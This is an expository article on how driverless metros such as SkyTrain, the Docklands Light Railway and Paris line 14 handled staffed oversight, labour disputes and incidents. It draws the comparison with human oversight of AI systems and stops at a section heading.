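# Why staffed oversight persists or disappears after machines can operate alone: the record of driverless metros

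## Grades of automation and what the staff of a metro do

A driverless metro is an urban railway on which computers start the trains, drive them, stop them at stations and work the doors. Vancouver opened one, SkyTrain, in 1986, and London opened another, the Docklands Light Railway, at about the same time. Vancouver's trains normally carry no staff, but every Docklands train carries an employee even though computers drive it. *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (2014), a review that Vancouver's transport authority commissioned from McNeil Management Services, estimated that putting staff on every train could add almost $20 million a year to an operating budget of $107 million.

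A train that needs no driver may still have a staff member on board, decades after the technology was shown to work. Staffed oversight means that a person must be present, or watch remotely, while a machine operates, and can intervene. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the machine can do the task, whether a person is still present, and whether that person can change what happens. The same questions now come up about AI systems, and metro operators have dealt with them for more than forty years.

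### Protection, driving and supervision

Engineers divide train control into three layers. The protection layer keeps trains from colliding or going too fast. An interlocking makes it impossible to set points and signals in conflicting positions. Each train gets a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a particular spot. The protection equipment calculates how fast the train can go and still stop before that spot, assuming worst-case braking, and applies the emergency brake if the train goes faster.

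Automatic driving sits on top of that. ERA (2024), the European Union's railway agency, describes it for main lines as regulating speed, stopping the train accurately at the platform and, on some systems, opening and closing the doors. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), an international standard for metro control systems, uses speed to illustrate the difference between the two layers. It classes keeping a train within a few kilometres an hour of a target as ordinary control, and commanding the emergency brake above a set limit as safety-related control. ERA (2024) writes in its operational requirements that automatic driving "is not a safety critical system", so other equipment has to meet any safety requirement.

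Line supervision sets the routes of all the trains on a line and adjusts their running to keep to the timetable, which signallers used to do. Staff oversee it from a control centre, where they supervise all the line's trains and direct people to faults.

This split helps to explain why automatic driving on its own changes staffing so little. On a line with full protection, the driver no longer keeps trains apart, and a computer that drives badly will usually cause a delay long before it causes a crash. The person in the cab still has to watch the track ahead and deal with the doors, the passengers and any faults on the train.

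### The scale from GoA0 to GoA4

The Grade of Automation (GoA) is a scale from 0 to 4 that describes how functions are divided between the machine and the staff. The allocation below follows IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), the safety standard for driverless lines, and the simpler scheme in *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) by UITP, the public transport industry's international association.

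| Grade | Starts the train | Drives and stops it | Closes the doors | Handles disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0, driving on sight | Driver | Driver, by eye | Driver or conductor | Staff on board |
| GoA1, manual driving with protection | Driver | Driver, within enforced limits | Driver or conductor | Staff on board |
| GoA2, automatic driving | Driver or system | System | Driver or conductor | Staff on board |
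| GoA3, attended operation | System | System | Attendant or system | Attendant |
| GoA4, unattended operation | System | System | System | System, control-centre staff, or both |

The two bodies disagree about the bottom right-hand cell, which covers disruption at GoA4. UITP enters it as "automatic", while IEC gives emergencies to the system "and/or" the staff in the control centre. IEC's version is accurate, and UITP has more or less conceded this. UITP's *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019) argues for driverless lines but acknowledges that in a big failure the operator still needs trained staff who can deal with complex problems.

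The IEC's table is also much more detailed, and it shows which steps are hard. At GoA1 the system already keeps trains apart, and at GoA2 it also keeps them at a safe speed and drives them. At GoA3 it must also prevent collisions with obstacles and people on the track, because nobody is watching from the front of the train any more. At GoA4 it must also put trains into and out of service, detect faulty trains, and handle emergencies.

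Trains of the same grade can have different numbers of staff on board. A GoA2 train may run with a single driver who also works the doors (one-person operation) or with a driver and a conductor (a two-person crew). UITP counts a line as fully automated if its trains are designed to be able to run without staff on board, and 64 lines met this definition at the end of 2018. An operator can still put attendants (staff who do not normally drive) on these trains.

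### What a driver does besides driving

Helsinki once planned to automate its metro fully in 2014, and Finnish researchers studied what would be lost without drivers. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) reports three linked studies, which found that drivers anticipate, observe and interpret events around the train and link the other people in the system. The paper warned that full automation could harm service and raise safety issues if nobody accounted for those roles. Helsinki has not tested that forecast. Full automation would most likely need more investment in tunnels and underground stations, and the decision must wait, according to *Improving metro capacity and reliability*, a project page from the city's transport company, Kaupunkiliikenne. The company's *Become a driver* page still offers paid training for metro drivers.

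Other operators have replaced the driver's roles one by one. Watching the track and the platform edge takes the most equipment, and UITP names it as the main remaining extra cost of a driverless system. The usual substitute is platform screen doors, barriers at the platform edge that open only when a train has stopped in position. At the end of 2018, 77 percent of stations on fully automated lines had them. Bull explains in *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* that they are awkward to fit to old stations, because a curved platform has no straight edge for them, and where two types of train share a platform, the screen doors cannot line up with both. British rules still require them for new unattended lines.

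The alternative is to leave the platform edge open and detect whatever falls onto the track. Nuremberg has cameras and radar on its platforms and obstacle detection in the track bed, according to Fraunhofer's *Safe and driverless public transport*. Vancouver's SkyTrain uses pressure plates on one line and optical sensors on another, and McNeil Management Services found that these detectors accounted for about half of all delays. Ten pounds of pressure sets off a plate, and a train passing over a soft drink can produces that much. After SkyTrain adjusted the sensitivity, alarms rose from fewer than 300 a month to about 450, and emergency braking rose from almost 125 times a month to almost 275. An attendant had to go to the platform, look, and clear each alarm, which took from 3 minutes to more than 15. Birds and blown newspaper caused many of the alarms, and a driver would have recognised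 them at a glance.

When closing the doors, a driver has to judge whether anyone is caught in them, and drivers sometimes get this wrong. *Serious accident at Clapham South tube station* (2016), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how a London train's doors closed on a passenger's coat in 2015 and the train dragged her along the platform before she fell beneath it. On driverless lines, sensors in the doors check for trapped people and objects and prevent the train from leaving if they detect any.

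Drivers also keep faulty trains running. Without them, control-centre staff can reset some equipment remotely, and a working train can couple itself to a broken-down one and move it. Roving staff, who move around the line instead of riding one train, handle the remaining faults. UITP admits that an unattended line cannot keep a train in service with a minor defect that a driver could have worked around, but counts this as a benefit because it forces operators to maintain their trains better.

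Builders of new tunnels provide a walkway beside the track so that passengers who evacuate a train have somewhere to go before staff arrive. Many older tunnels have no room for one, and Bull puts the cost of widening one London line at billions of pounds. Passengers' questions and alarms go by intercom to the control centre, where staff can see inside the train through cameras. These staff may also have powers that drivers once had. On Sydney's unattended metro, a passenger can pull an emergency door release, but the procedure of the operator, MTS, requires a controller to authorise the opening while the train is in communication.

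### Stopping as the safe state

This works because a metro has a safe state, a condition it can enter when something happens that it cannot handle. For a train, this is a standstill, if necessary with the power off. Stopping is safe because the train has the track to itself and the protection layer holds back the trains behind it. Designers of a driverless line therefore do not have to foresee every event, as long as they ensure that the train stops when something unforeseen happens.

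A train halted between stations is in a safe state, but its passengers are not yet in a "safe place", which the IEC defines separately as somewhere they can get out with a minimum of risk, such as a station or a refuge on the line. Passengers will not wait on a halted train indefinitely.

On 17 July 2014, a circuit board failed in one of the control computers of Vancouver's SkyTrain, and every train in the zone it controlled stopped. The first attendant reached a train after 24 minutes. At about half an hour, passengers began to let themselves out and walk along the guideway. The control centre cut the power to protect them, but this also cut the ventilation in the remaining trains on a warm afternoon, which gave the passengers still on board a reason to leave. The operating rules allowed staff to drive only one train at a time by hand. It took two hours to clear the zone and six to restore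 the service, and nobody was hurt.

McNeil Management Services proposed that staff should be able to reach any stopped train within about 20 minutes, and that SkyTrain should buy an automatic restart function, which it had chosen not to buy in 1994. The transport authority, TransLink (2014), accepted all 20 of the review's recommendations, at an estimated cost of $71 million. Staffing every train would cost the same amount in between three and four years.

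Smoke makes passengers far less patient, and a driver on board does not necessarily calm them. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) describes a London train that stopped in May 2023 with two cars in the tunnel and four at the platform. The train had a driver, but there was smoke inside and the doors were shut. About 100 of an estimated 500 passengers climbed out through the windows and the doors between the cars. RAIB (2024) quotes Andrew Hall, the chief inspector, as saying that staff had not given passengers suitable information and that passengers had not seen staff take the action they expected.

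### Where oversight can sit

People can oversee a metro from the train, from the control centre, or from an outside body that certifies and inspects the railway. A driver or attendant can smell smoke and act within seconds, but only on their own train. Automation tends to weaken this advantage. The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, includes an analysis of Swedish train driving in which the move to GoA2 turns drivers into monitors and exposes them to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. It is a desk study, so it identifies a risk but does not measure how far drivers' skills decline.

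Control centre staff oversee every train at once, but they depend on their screens and telephones. On 21 July 2014, four days after the first failure, an electrician working with an uninsulated screwdriver tripped a breaker and blacked out most of SkyTrain's control room. The trains kept running safely without supervision. The staff assumed the trains had stopped, and after 13 minutes they reset the main power switch to bring their equipment back. That shut down the train control computers and halted the whole network for nearly five hours, stranding passengers. McNeil Management Services notes that if the staff had known trains were still moving, they could have used a routine that brings every train to a station first.

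Outside bodies help decide the terms on which trains may run, but they do not watch trains in motion, so their work is not staffed oversight. Under the IEC safety standard, the railway authority must agree with the safety regulator on which risks are tolerable. In Washington, the metro needed the concurrence of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) to switch on automatic door operation, and got it in stages between December 2023 and June 2024. The commission continued to track improper door operations afterwards. WMSC's *Improper Door Operations* (2025) records 18 by mid-July 2025, compared with 10 in the same period a year earlier. The causes included human error, such as pressing a button to open the doors.

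This kind of oversight is slow. A train on London's Jubilee line travelled with its doors open in September 2018, and the British rail regulator closed three of the resulting recommendations almost five years later, in a letter titled *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (Stewart, 2023). *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (Stewart, 2025) still listed two of three recommendations as open nearly two years after the incident.

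### One door fault at each grade

If a door will not lock on a train standing at a station, the driver at GoA0 or GoA1 walks back, closes it by hand and locks it out of use, or else empties the train. At GoA2 the driver does the same, and automatic driving then resumes. At GoA3 the attendant does this, and may well be closer to the door. At GoA4 control centre staff receive the alarm, try to clear it remotely and, if they cannot, send somebody.

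Sydney's M1 line had such a fault shortly after eight in the morning on 2 April 2025. O'Sullivan (2025) reported in *Metro passengers left hanging on as door stays open on driverless train* that the operations centre failed to fix a door remotely at Chatswood station, and the packed train went on towards Crows Nest with the door open and two staff members standing beside it. Peter Regan, Sydney Metro's chief executive, told reporters that early findings pointed to human error. He said somebody had overridden the door manually without following the whole procedure, so it was not fully secured. On that account, the train left with an open door because of the one step done by hand. Regan added that the control centre had applied the emergency brakes. City Hub reported in *Sydney Metro Testing Begins in South-West as Door Incident Triggers Safety Review* that the national regulator was looking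 into the incident.

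## Trains that drove themselves with crews aboard, 1952 to 1979

When Paris first tried automatic driving in the early 1950s, every metro train had a crew of two, a driver and a conductor. They belonged to separate branches of the RATP, the Paris transport authority. The drivers' branch, Traction, extended up to the engineers responsible for the trains. The conductors' branch, Mouvement, also covered the stations and the staff who tried to keep trains on schedule.

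### The shuttle at Porte des Lilas

The trial took place on a 750-metre shuttle track between Porte des Lilas and Pré-Saint-Gervais, away from the rest of the network. The sociologist Robin Foot dates it from 1952, when the RATP's first rubber-tyred train went into service there (*Automatisation du métro et qualité de service*, 1988). *Recent automatic driving applications, in the Paris underground*, by two RATP engineers, puts the first tests in 1951. Equipment on the train read a programme laid along the track and applied the motors or brakes to control the speed and stops. The RATP ended the experiment after four years.

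Its engineers later had trouble saying why. One wrote in 1969 that the trial had been conclusive, but that the need for automation was less clearly felt at the time. Foot finds such explanations weak and looks instead at what else the RATP tried in that decade. It bought articulated trains that staff could split in two for quiet hours. In 1953 it opened a control post at Saint-Lazare station, from which one man could hold back trains along a whole line by working signals at the platform ends. It also tested rubber tyres, which gave faster acceleration and harder braking. Only the tyres spread, although they required new track and did little for capacity, which depends much more on how long trains stand at platforms than on how fast they run between stations. The control post was the cheapest of the four projects and perhaps the most effective, but the RATP did not extend the idea until the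 mid-1960s.

Foot attributes the outcome to rivalry between the branches. Central control would have put Traction under Mouvement's orders, and automatic driving would have removed the skill on which Traction based its standing. Tyres made the individual train and its driver matter more, which suited the engineers who designed trains. He says explicitly that the drivers' bargaining strength need not have decided the outcome. In his account, the drivers benefited because their superiors were defending the same branch.

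This is an inference based on which projects survived, and Foot cites no record of the decision. A shortage of money does not easily explain the choice, because it should have led the RATP to pick the control post over the tyres, although the RATP did have little to invest until 1959. The problem with the articulated trains was that the layout of the terminals made them awkward to split.

Drivers' pay also rewarded saving electricity. *Le voyageur, l'électricité et le conducteur* (Foot, 1991) describes cabs that had an electricity meter but no speedometer. In the 1950s a bonus for saving current came to slightly more than 10 percent of a driver's basic pay, and drivers competed over a monthly ranking of who had used the least. They saved current by letting the train coast, which required knowing the line well. The automatic system hardly coasted, and in the 1980s drivers who had worked both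 with and without it complained that it was brutal.

### New York, London and San Francisco

In January 1962, New York's transit authority went further than Paris and put an automatic train into passenger service on the 42nd Street shuttle between Times Square and Grand Central. The Transport Workers Union, led by Michael Quill, opposed the train, threatened to strike, and demanded a motorman on board. The authority agreed to carry one on standby in case the equipment failed. A fire at Grand Central destroyed the train in April 1964, and the authority did not replace it. The rest of the subway kept its two-person crews, which later crew rules protected.

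London Transport tested automatic driving on existing lines from 1963, then built the Victoria line to use it. The line's first section opened in September 1968. An operator sat in the cab, worked the doors and pressed a pair of buttons to start the train, which then drove itself to the next station. Other Underground lines still had a guard, the London name for the conductor. Because the Victoria line's operator didn't have to drive between stations, the operator could also do the guard's job.

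In the United States, the Lindenwold line between Philadelphia and its New Jersey suburbs opened in 1969, and BART, in the San Francisco Bay Area, opened in 1972. Both ran automatically driven trains with a single operator on board. BART was a new railway with no metro drivers to displace, so a union defending existing jobs cannot fully explain why its trains had operators. The operators still had duties other than driving. Three weeks after BART opened, a train ran off the end of the line at Fremont because a control component had failed.

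### Paris removes the conductor

By the mid-1960s crowding and delays on the Paris metro had become intolerable, and a new management recruited nearly 400 engineers and managers to modernise it. The RATP tried automatic driving again on line 11 in 1967. During the 1970s it equipped lines 4, 1, 3 and 7 for automatic driving, and then almost all the others. A cable along the track carried the speed programme. The driver gave the command to start, and the train then drove itself, obeying the signals.

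Two cheaper pieces of equipment came with automatic driving. Closed-circuit television let the driver see the doors from the cab, and a high-frequency telephone connected him to the control centre. Once he had these and no longer had to drive, he could do the conductor's work too. Management planned to abolish 1,063 conductors' posts between 1972 and 1977. Most of the conductors became drivers or station staff, and by 1983 one-person operation was normal on every line. Where the new trains arrived before automatic driving, the conductor rode in the cab beside the driver until it was introduced.

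So automation removed staff in Paris, but not the people whose task the machine had taken over. The same thing happened on the Victoria line. Someone who checks only whether a train still has staff on board could easily miss this.

### The strike of October 1971

The drivers' major strike came in the middle of this change, but it was over pay. Drivers ranked as operating staff, yet they earned as much as the lowest grade of supervisor recruited by examination. After the upheavals of May 1968, the RATP had agreed to redraw its pay scale, which dated from the late 1940s. Negotiations began in March 1970 and failed, and in July 1971 the board adopted a new scale without agreement, ending the drivers' parity with those supervisors. The RATP had also just merged Traction and Mouvement at supervisor level and raised the pay of Mouvement's supervisors, so the drivers were losing ground to people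 they had long considered rivals.

They stopped work on Tuesday 5 October. Reuters' *Government enlists help on Seine pleasure boats to keep Paris moving* (1971) reported that more than 2,000 were on strike and that traffic jams were some of the worst in years. By the fourth day the government had put seven pleasure boats into service on the Seine, with little effect. Offices shortened their hours. On 13 October the prime minister, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, said on television that the strike had caused severe trouble for at least five million people.

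The CGT, a confederation open to all grades, led the strike jointly with the Syndicat Autonome Traction (SAT), a drivers' union. The two were normally opponents, and the SAT had grown up around 1950 in opposition to the CGT. The drivers went back to work after eleven days without a gain to match the disruption.

The one concession on record was a higher grade at the end of a driver's career, due in 1973. It is mentioned in a leaflet by factory workers who had visited a striking depot and who dismissed it as a sop. The leaflet, reprinted in La Presse anarchiste's *Grève du métro* (2019), is partisan and as hostile to the unions as to management, but it records grievances that the pay dispute tends to hide. Drivers told the visitors that they had stayed on the same pay index since 1960 and stood to lose about 60 francs. They also expected that each train would soon have a single employee "who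 will do everything", as on the new buses. They said they had offered to work unpaid during the strike, carrying workers free for two hours each morning and evening, but management refused on safety grounds.

Foot says the conflict came to centre on pay parity and did not become a challenge to modernisation. He interprets the outcome as a tacit bargain in which the drivers kept the outward signs of their status and accepted the official story that automation was a success. The later facts fit this interpretation fairly well. Drivers kept their pay differential through the 1970s and worked fewer split shifts, and when Foot wrote in 1991 they again, or still, had parity with the first grade of supervisors. A plan to automate the work done at station stops was dropped in the years after the strike. The SAT opposed it, but it was also hard to make work and would have saved no staff, so its failure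 is weak evidence of union power.

### A simpler job with the same power to stop trains

The main theme of Bouvier (1983), in *Technologies et effets socio-professionnels*, is the loss of skill and standing that automation brought to drivers. The study, done for the French transport ministry, drew on interviews and long observation inside the RATP. One driver said that a four-year-old could now drive the train. Others described monotony, or the feeling of watching somebody else drive. Former conductors were also becoming drivers. By the drivers' own account, 80 to 85 percent of candidates had once failed the examinations for the grade.

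None of this made strikes less effective. Management could not stockpile journeys before a strike or make up lost ones afterwards, and each train still needed someone to start it and close its doors. When a train broke down, controllers could see where it was but not what was wrong with it, and could only talk the driver through a repair. One-person operation arguably increased the drivers' leverage, because a train that had once needed two grades of staff now depended entirely on one. Some at the RATP had hoped that automatic driving would break the drivers' hold on the service, but it did not, because the rules still required a qualified person who could step in when something failed.

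Lyon tried to prevent such a group from forming. Its metro opened in 1978, and its managers, with Paris in mind, wanted bus and metro drivers to have the same pay and grade. They therefore defined the metro driver's job narrowly. Controllers would diagnose faults and prescribe the remedy, and drivers would carry it out, so that drivers could not cite a special technical skill when they asked for more money. Foot reports that the radio link was so bad that both sides had to repeat themselves, and that the procedure delayed trains and was often ignored by drivers and controllers. Automatic driving did not become reliable until 1985, and drivers drove by hand for most of the first five years.

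Metro drivers in Lyon struck for separate pay, notably in 1979, but did not get it. The main unions there also wanted a single pay scale for buses and metro. Drivers in the two cities had broadly the same technology and the same power to stop trains, but their pay differed because of how their unions chose to organise.

### The electronic brain

In July 1966, before the authority had opened its first full-scale control centre, an RATP document suggested that central control might be only a stage, after which an "electronic brain" would take over almost everything still left to human initiative. By 1969 the head of the authority's technical studies was describing a network of computers that would link ticket machines, control centres and accounts, and perhaps also record staff hours and assign people to posts. The remaining employees would mostly watch machines.

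The forecast soon proved wrong. The control centre for line 1 opened in June 1967 with a program meant to regulate the trains automatically. Engineers struggled to get the program right, train crews found its instructions hard to read, and the RATP abandoned it that year. The centre still improved the service, largely because controllers could now see every train and telephone its driver, although the engineers had considered the telephone secondary.

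The RATP got a second surprise on line 7 in 1969, when capacity rose by about 15 percent without automatic driving. It had used old trains and only displayed departure times to the crews so that they would not linger at platforms. The result undercut the main operating argument for automatic driving, and Foot notes that some managers came to doubt whether automatic driving had much to do with punctuality.

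Those doubts helped bring manual driving back. Drivers were passing signals at danger, especially around the terminals, and both management and the SAT blamed the loss of practice. Foot is more cautious about this explanation, since the network now had many more signals and some were hard to see. In 1978 the RATP chose a system in which the driver drove by hand while equipment checked that he was alert and stopped the train if it passed a signal at danger. When the system spread in the 1980s, the rules still required automatic driving at the busiest times, when trains ran less than two minutes apart. Many drivers drove by hand even then, with no visible harm to the service, and supervisors had unofficial instructions to leave them alone.

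Engineers were right that a machine could drive the train and that staff numbers would fall, but they misjudged which jobs would go and how much the remaining staff would still have to do. This kind of mistake became clear faster at the ticket barriers. Automatic ticket-punching machines replaced the staff at the platform entrances from 1972, and fare evasion rose so sharply that in 1973 management brought back manual ticket checks at some stations.

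Removing the last crew member from the train raised a harder problem, which the programmes of the 1960s had largely ignored. According to Foot, the RATP's long debate about driverless trains stalled over how to seal the platform from the track and who would be responsible if a train with no driver ran over and killed a passenger. A driver interviewed for Bouvier's study said the reason was money, and that management would already have removed the driver if it could have duplicated the equipment on the train.

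## The first lines without drivers, 1981 to 1998

The RATP's debate about driverless trains had stalled partly over how to seal platforms from the track. This was much easier to do on a new line, where builders could lay out straight platforms, put doors along the edge and order trains to match, without closing a working station.

The extra cost was also small relative to the cost of a new line. Hernández (2010), in *Championing the case for automated metros*, estimates that signalling and control for unattended operation can cost up to 30 percent more than usual, but that this adds only about 3 percent to a new line's budget, because civil engineering costs far more. Protecting the platform edge and the track costs extra, but operators can offset this by buying about a tenth fewer trains, since automatic trains run faster and closer together. These are rough averages, and Hernández worked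 for UITP, which argues for automation. The finances are less favourable on a working line, because the operator also has to replace signalling, refit or replace trains, and fit barriers into old stations.

A new line also had no drivers who stood to lose their jobs, but this was not enough on its own, since BART was new too and still had operators. Foot points out that the early driverless lines in Kobe, Osaka, Lille and Vancouver were all light metros, with smaller trains than an ordinary metro. On full-size metros with automatic driving, drivers had stayed on as monitors.

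### Kobe, Lille and Vancouver

Small driverless vehicles had carried people around American airports, universities and parks since about 1970. Japan and France were the first countries to use unattended trains for ordinary public transport. Kobe's Port Liner opened in 1981 on an elevated guideway between the city centre and Port Island, an artificial island in the harbour. Doors at the platform edge kept passengers off the track. Osaka opened a similar line in 1981, and a train there ran into the buffers in 1993.

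Lille followed in 1983 with a line between the city and the new town of Villeneuve-d'Ascq. Its system, called VAL, also had platform screen doors. The metro was at first organised separately from the rest of the city's public transport, so its managers did not have to fit the new jobs into an existing structure. Foot reports that this separation caused its own problems, and that the authorities later decided to merge the two organisations.

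Vancouver's SkyTrain carried its first passengers in December 1985 and began regular service in January 1986. Most of the line ran on an elevated guideway, but the platform edges were open, so detectors stopped the trains if something fell onto the track. Staff worked in the control centre and moved around the line to deal with alarms, passengers and broken-down trains. SkyTrain showed that a railway could run without drivers or platform doors, although relying on detectors caused false alarms.

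### Lyon changes its plans during construction

Lyon was the first city to attempt unattended operation on a full-size metro, and it decided to do so late. Work on line D began in 1983. Engineers originally designed it to match the city's other rubber-tyred lines, with a driver on every train, and planned to open the first stage, 9.2 kilometres long with 12 stations, in 1987. On 13 December 1985, SYTRAL, the public body that owned the network, chose to automate the line completely. The new project, known as Maggaly, ruled out any permanent staff on the trains.

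By the end of 1985 the builders had finished much of the civil engineering, so Foot considers the decision equivalent to automating an existing line. The most visible result was that line D had no platform screen doors. *Lyon Metro Ligne D*, a page on the reference site UrbanRail.Net, describes an infrared system that stops the trains, used in place of platform doors, and sensors in the train doors that detect trapped clothes and bags. The infrared system can stop the trains only once somebody is already on the track, whereas platform doors keep people off it.

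The project's promoters expected that removing drivers would save money and improve the service. Foot argues that, to show a saving, they left out investment and counted only running costs. In his account, they treated the cost of materials as fixed, so they could cut only staff, even if this meant spending more on equipment. Foot believes an honest comparison of civil engineering, equipment and operation would have ruled the project out, but he gives no calculation.

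Foot is more convincing on service. Managers complained that they could not reschedule trains after a delay because of drivers' working hours. Foot replies that if the timetable matches demand, running the delayed trains at the end of the rush hour does not help passengers who needed them at the start. He also points out that each terminal on Lyon's older lines had a single siding for turning trains round, which limited how often trains could run, with or without drivers. In 1983 those lines had 32 trains, 9 of them surplus, partly because planners had overestimated how many the track could take.

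Lyon could also have limited automation, as Paris was doing by bringing back manual driving, and given staff more responsibility for safety. J. Pernot, the head of Lyon's metro, recognised this alternative but thought it ran against the history of guided transport. French manufacturers also had an interest in the outcome, since success at Lyon could open a market in modernising old metros around the world.

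Foot wrote in 1988, before the line opened, so he could criticise the reasoning but not the results. The project was already late. Alstom delivered the trains in 1988, but according to Wikipedia's *MPL 85* they entered service only in 1991, when the line opened. Drivers operated them at first, and unattended operation began in 1992. This was the second time Lyon had opened a metro before its automation was ready. Using drivers let the city open the finished tunnel without waiting for the software.

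Lyon's single pay scale for bus and metro drivers probably made the switch easier. A metro driver no longer needed on line D could return to the buses at the same grade, whereas a Paris driver had a separate status to lose. This is inferred from the pay structure, not from what the unions said about line D.

### London puts an attendant on every train

London was planning its own automatic railway at the same time, with much less money. The Docklands Light Railway was meant to bring development to the abandoned docks east of the City. According to the Open University, its builders completed 13 kilometres in two years for £77 million, making extensive use of disused freight lines. It opened to the public on 31 August 1987 with 11 trains and 15 stations (Intelligent Transport, *Celebrating 30 years of the DLR*).

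The trains drove themselves, but the project team and the Railway Inspectorate, which had to approve the railway as safe, both worried that a passenger might be caught in the doors as a train moved off. *Untold Stories Of The DLR's Early Years* (M@, 2025) quotes an anonymous senior member of the team, who said the inspectors asked the railway to "either have somebody on the train or somebody on the platform". "We had fewer trains than platforms," the team member said, "so we put somebody on the train."

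So the regulator required a person, and the railway put that person on the train because staffing the stations would have taken more people. This is one person's memory of events almost forty years earlier, but the staffing numbers support it. Eleven trains needed 11 people at a time, while 15 stations, most with more than one platform, would have needed at least 15 and probably about twice as many. The Independent's *The strike-proof Docklands Light Railway has gone on strike* also reports that local groups were very worried about driverless trains and unstaffed stations. In March 1987 a test train ran off the end of the viaduct at Island Gardens, but somebody was driving it by hand.

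Vancouver had been running trains past open platforms with no staff on board for more than a year when Docklands opened, although the same team member thought Docklands was the first automatic railway in an unprotected environment. The Inspectorate's demand therefore reflected how much risk British regulators would accept from automatic doors, rather than a limit that applied to every railway.

### What the Docklands attendant does

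The attendant, first called a "train captain" and now a "passenger service agent", has one task at every stop, which is to close the doors. *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station on the Docklands Light Railway* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2017) describes the routine. When a train stops in the right place, the computer unlocks the doors and passengers open them with buttons. The attendant stands at a control panel beside one door and decides when the train should leave. He or she closes all the other doors, looks along the train to check that nobody is caught, and then closes the last one. Once the equipment detects that every door has locked, the train can leave under computer control.

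Between stations the attendant checks tickets and helps passengers. In bad weather, when the train is too crowded for the attendant to reach a door panel, or when somebody may be on the track, he or she can work from the driving position at the front instead. From there the attendant must use mirrors or screens to see the doors, and must also press a button to start the train.

If the automatic system fails, the attendant drives the train. In one form of manual driving, the protection layer still prevents speeding and stops the train if it has no route. If the signalling fails completely, the control centre can authorise the attendant to drive at up to 20 km/h with very little automatic protection.

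Early on 10 March 2009 the signalling failed across the Docklands Light Railway, and at 6.30 only 6 of the usual 30 trains were running. An attendant boarded a train at Poplar, which left at 8.18 under automatic control. The control centre had told him to stay at the front. At 10.00 another signalling fault stopped the train, and he began to drive by hand. Two minutes later it derailed at about 10 km/h on points that were set the wrong way. None of the 80 passengers was hurt. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010) found that the attendant had not noticed the points or their unlit indicator, and that the controller had been busy with another train. The investigators also judged that the training and assessment for driving over points in this mode were inadequate, which left attendants poorly prepared for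 the hardest conditions, when they had to take over.

Door closing has also gone wrong. At Bank station in February 2017, the doors trapped the drawstring of a passenger's coat. She had freed only one arm when the train left, pulling the coat off her and dragging it into the tunnel. She was not injured. The door sensors could detect a steel ruler one millimetre thick, but they missed the thin, flexible cord because it bent around the rubber edges. The Inspectorate's worry about the doors was therefore still partly justified thirty years later. The attendant could have held the train, but he did not see the cord. He was at the front because he believed that the train had a fault, although its data recorder showed none, and defects in the camera system meant that his screen did not show the leading door.

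The trains can also run without the attendant for a time. On 30 October 2007 one left West India Quay with passengers but no staff on board. It stopped normally at Westferry, where an attendant met it. In a statement published by Londonist (2007), the railway said that passengers had been safe throughout and that the control centre could take control of any train. This uneventful trip between neighbouring stations confirms that the train could drive itself, but it does not show what would have happened in a breakdown.

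The arrangement has lasted as the railway has grown. The operator, KeolisAmey (2025), still puts an attendant on every train. It runs more than 50 trains at the busiest times and serves 45 stations, most with at least two platforms, so staffing the platforms would still take more people than staffing the trains. The attendants belong to unions and can strike, as The Guardian (2012) pointed out when London's mayor was promoting driverless trains.

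### Paris line 14

The RATP did not have to redeploy any drivers when it built line 14, but it did have to introduce a driverless line into a company that employed many drivers. The French government approved the line at the end of the 1980s, and the RATP dug the tunnel between 1993 and 1996. Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* dates the opening to 15 October 1998, with seven stations between Madeleine and Bibliothèque François-Mitterrand. Line 14 was the first in Paris to run without any staff on its trains, and platform screen doors separated passengers from the track.

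In *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14*, Dunant (2008), the line's director, explained how the company had handled what he called the problem of the drivers. He wrote that nobody's job was directly at stake, but drivers across the network would see that the company could run a metro without them. Management therefore offered drivers from other lines the chance to become supervisors on line 14, where they would run the line from the control centre and manage the station staff. The move from an operating grade to a supervisory one was valuable to drivers after their long fight over parity with supervisors.

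During testing, the manufacturer's staff struggled to keep the trains moving smoothly. Dunant says that former drivers solved most of these problems within a few days of arriving in the control centre, because they knew how a railway behaves.

Dunant, who gives management's side, credits the offer with persuading the metro's staff to accept an automatic line. He describes a company decision about promotion, not a deal that the unions signed. Management and the unions did have a written procedure for disputes in general, a protocol of 30 May 1996 summarised in a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. They had to negotiate within five days of a difficulty arising, before the five days' notice that the law already required for a strike, and put their differences in writing if they failed to agree.

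The RATP's promises were also credible because its workforce was not shrinking. Segal (2000), in *Gérer la transition libérale au sein des entreprises publiques de transports urbains*, compared it with the Berlin and Rome networks, which cut their total staff by half within six years. Change was less brutal in Paris, where the company had more public support and more time to prepare. Dunant said the RATP employed about 30,000 people before it abolished bus conductors, ticket punchers and train conductors, and 45,000 by 2008.

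By then about 290 people worked on line 14, which carried 450,000 passengers a day. They ran the control centre, staffed the stations and maintained the trains and equipment. About 45 of them were supervisors, with three on duty in the control centre at a time. Supervisors alternated between several days there and several days out on the line, partly to avoid boredom. If a train broke down, the nearest supervisor ran through the tunnel to drive it by hand. Most staff came on secondment for two to six years and then returned to their old lines.

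The RATP used some of the labour it saved on trains to make staff more visible in stations. Joseph, Thiéry and colleagues write in *La mise en service de Météor* (2002) that a passenger was five times as likely to meet a mobile team on line 14 as on the rest of the network. They also describe the company's first control centre to combine train movements, equipment maintenance and station management. Staff who answered a passenger's intercom call could see the passenger on camera and send a colleague to help.

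The new arrangement changed who could stop the trains. On an ordinary line, if half the drivers strike, roughly half the trains run. On line 14, a strike by a few supervisors need not cancel any trains, because others can take their places, but a strike by nearly all of them would close the whole line. Dunant said that such closures had happened on other automatic networks, but never on his. In 2007, when pension disputes disrupted much of the network, no supervisor on line 14 went on strike. Journalists reported that the line was running because it was automatic. This annoyed Dunant, because the supervisors could have shut it down but chose to work.

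## Converting working lines in Nuremberg and Paris, 2001 to 2026

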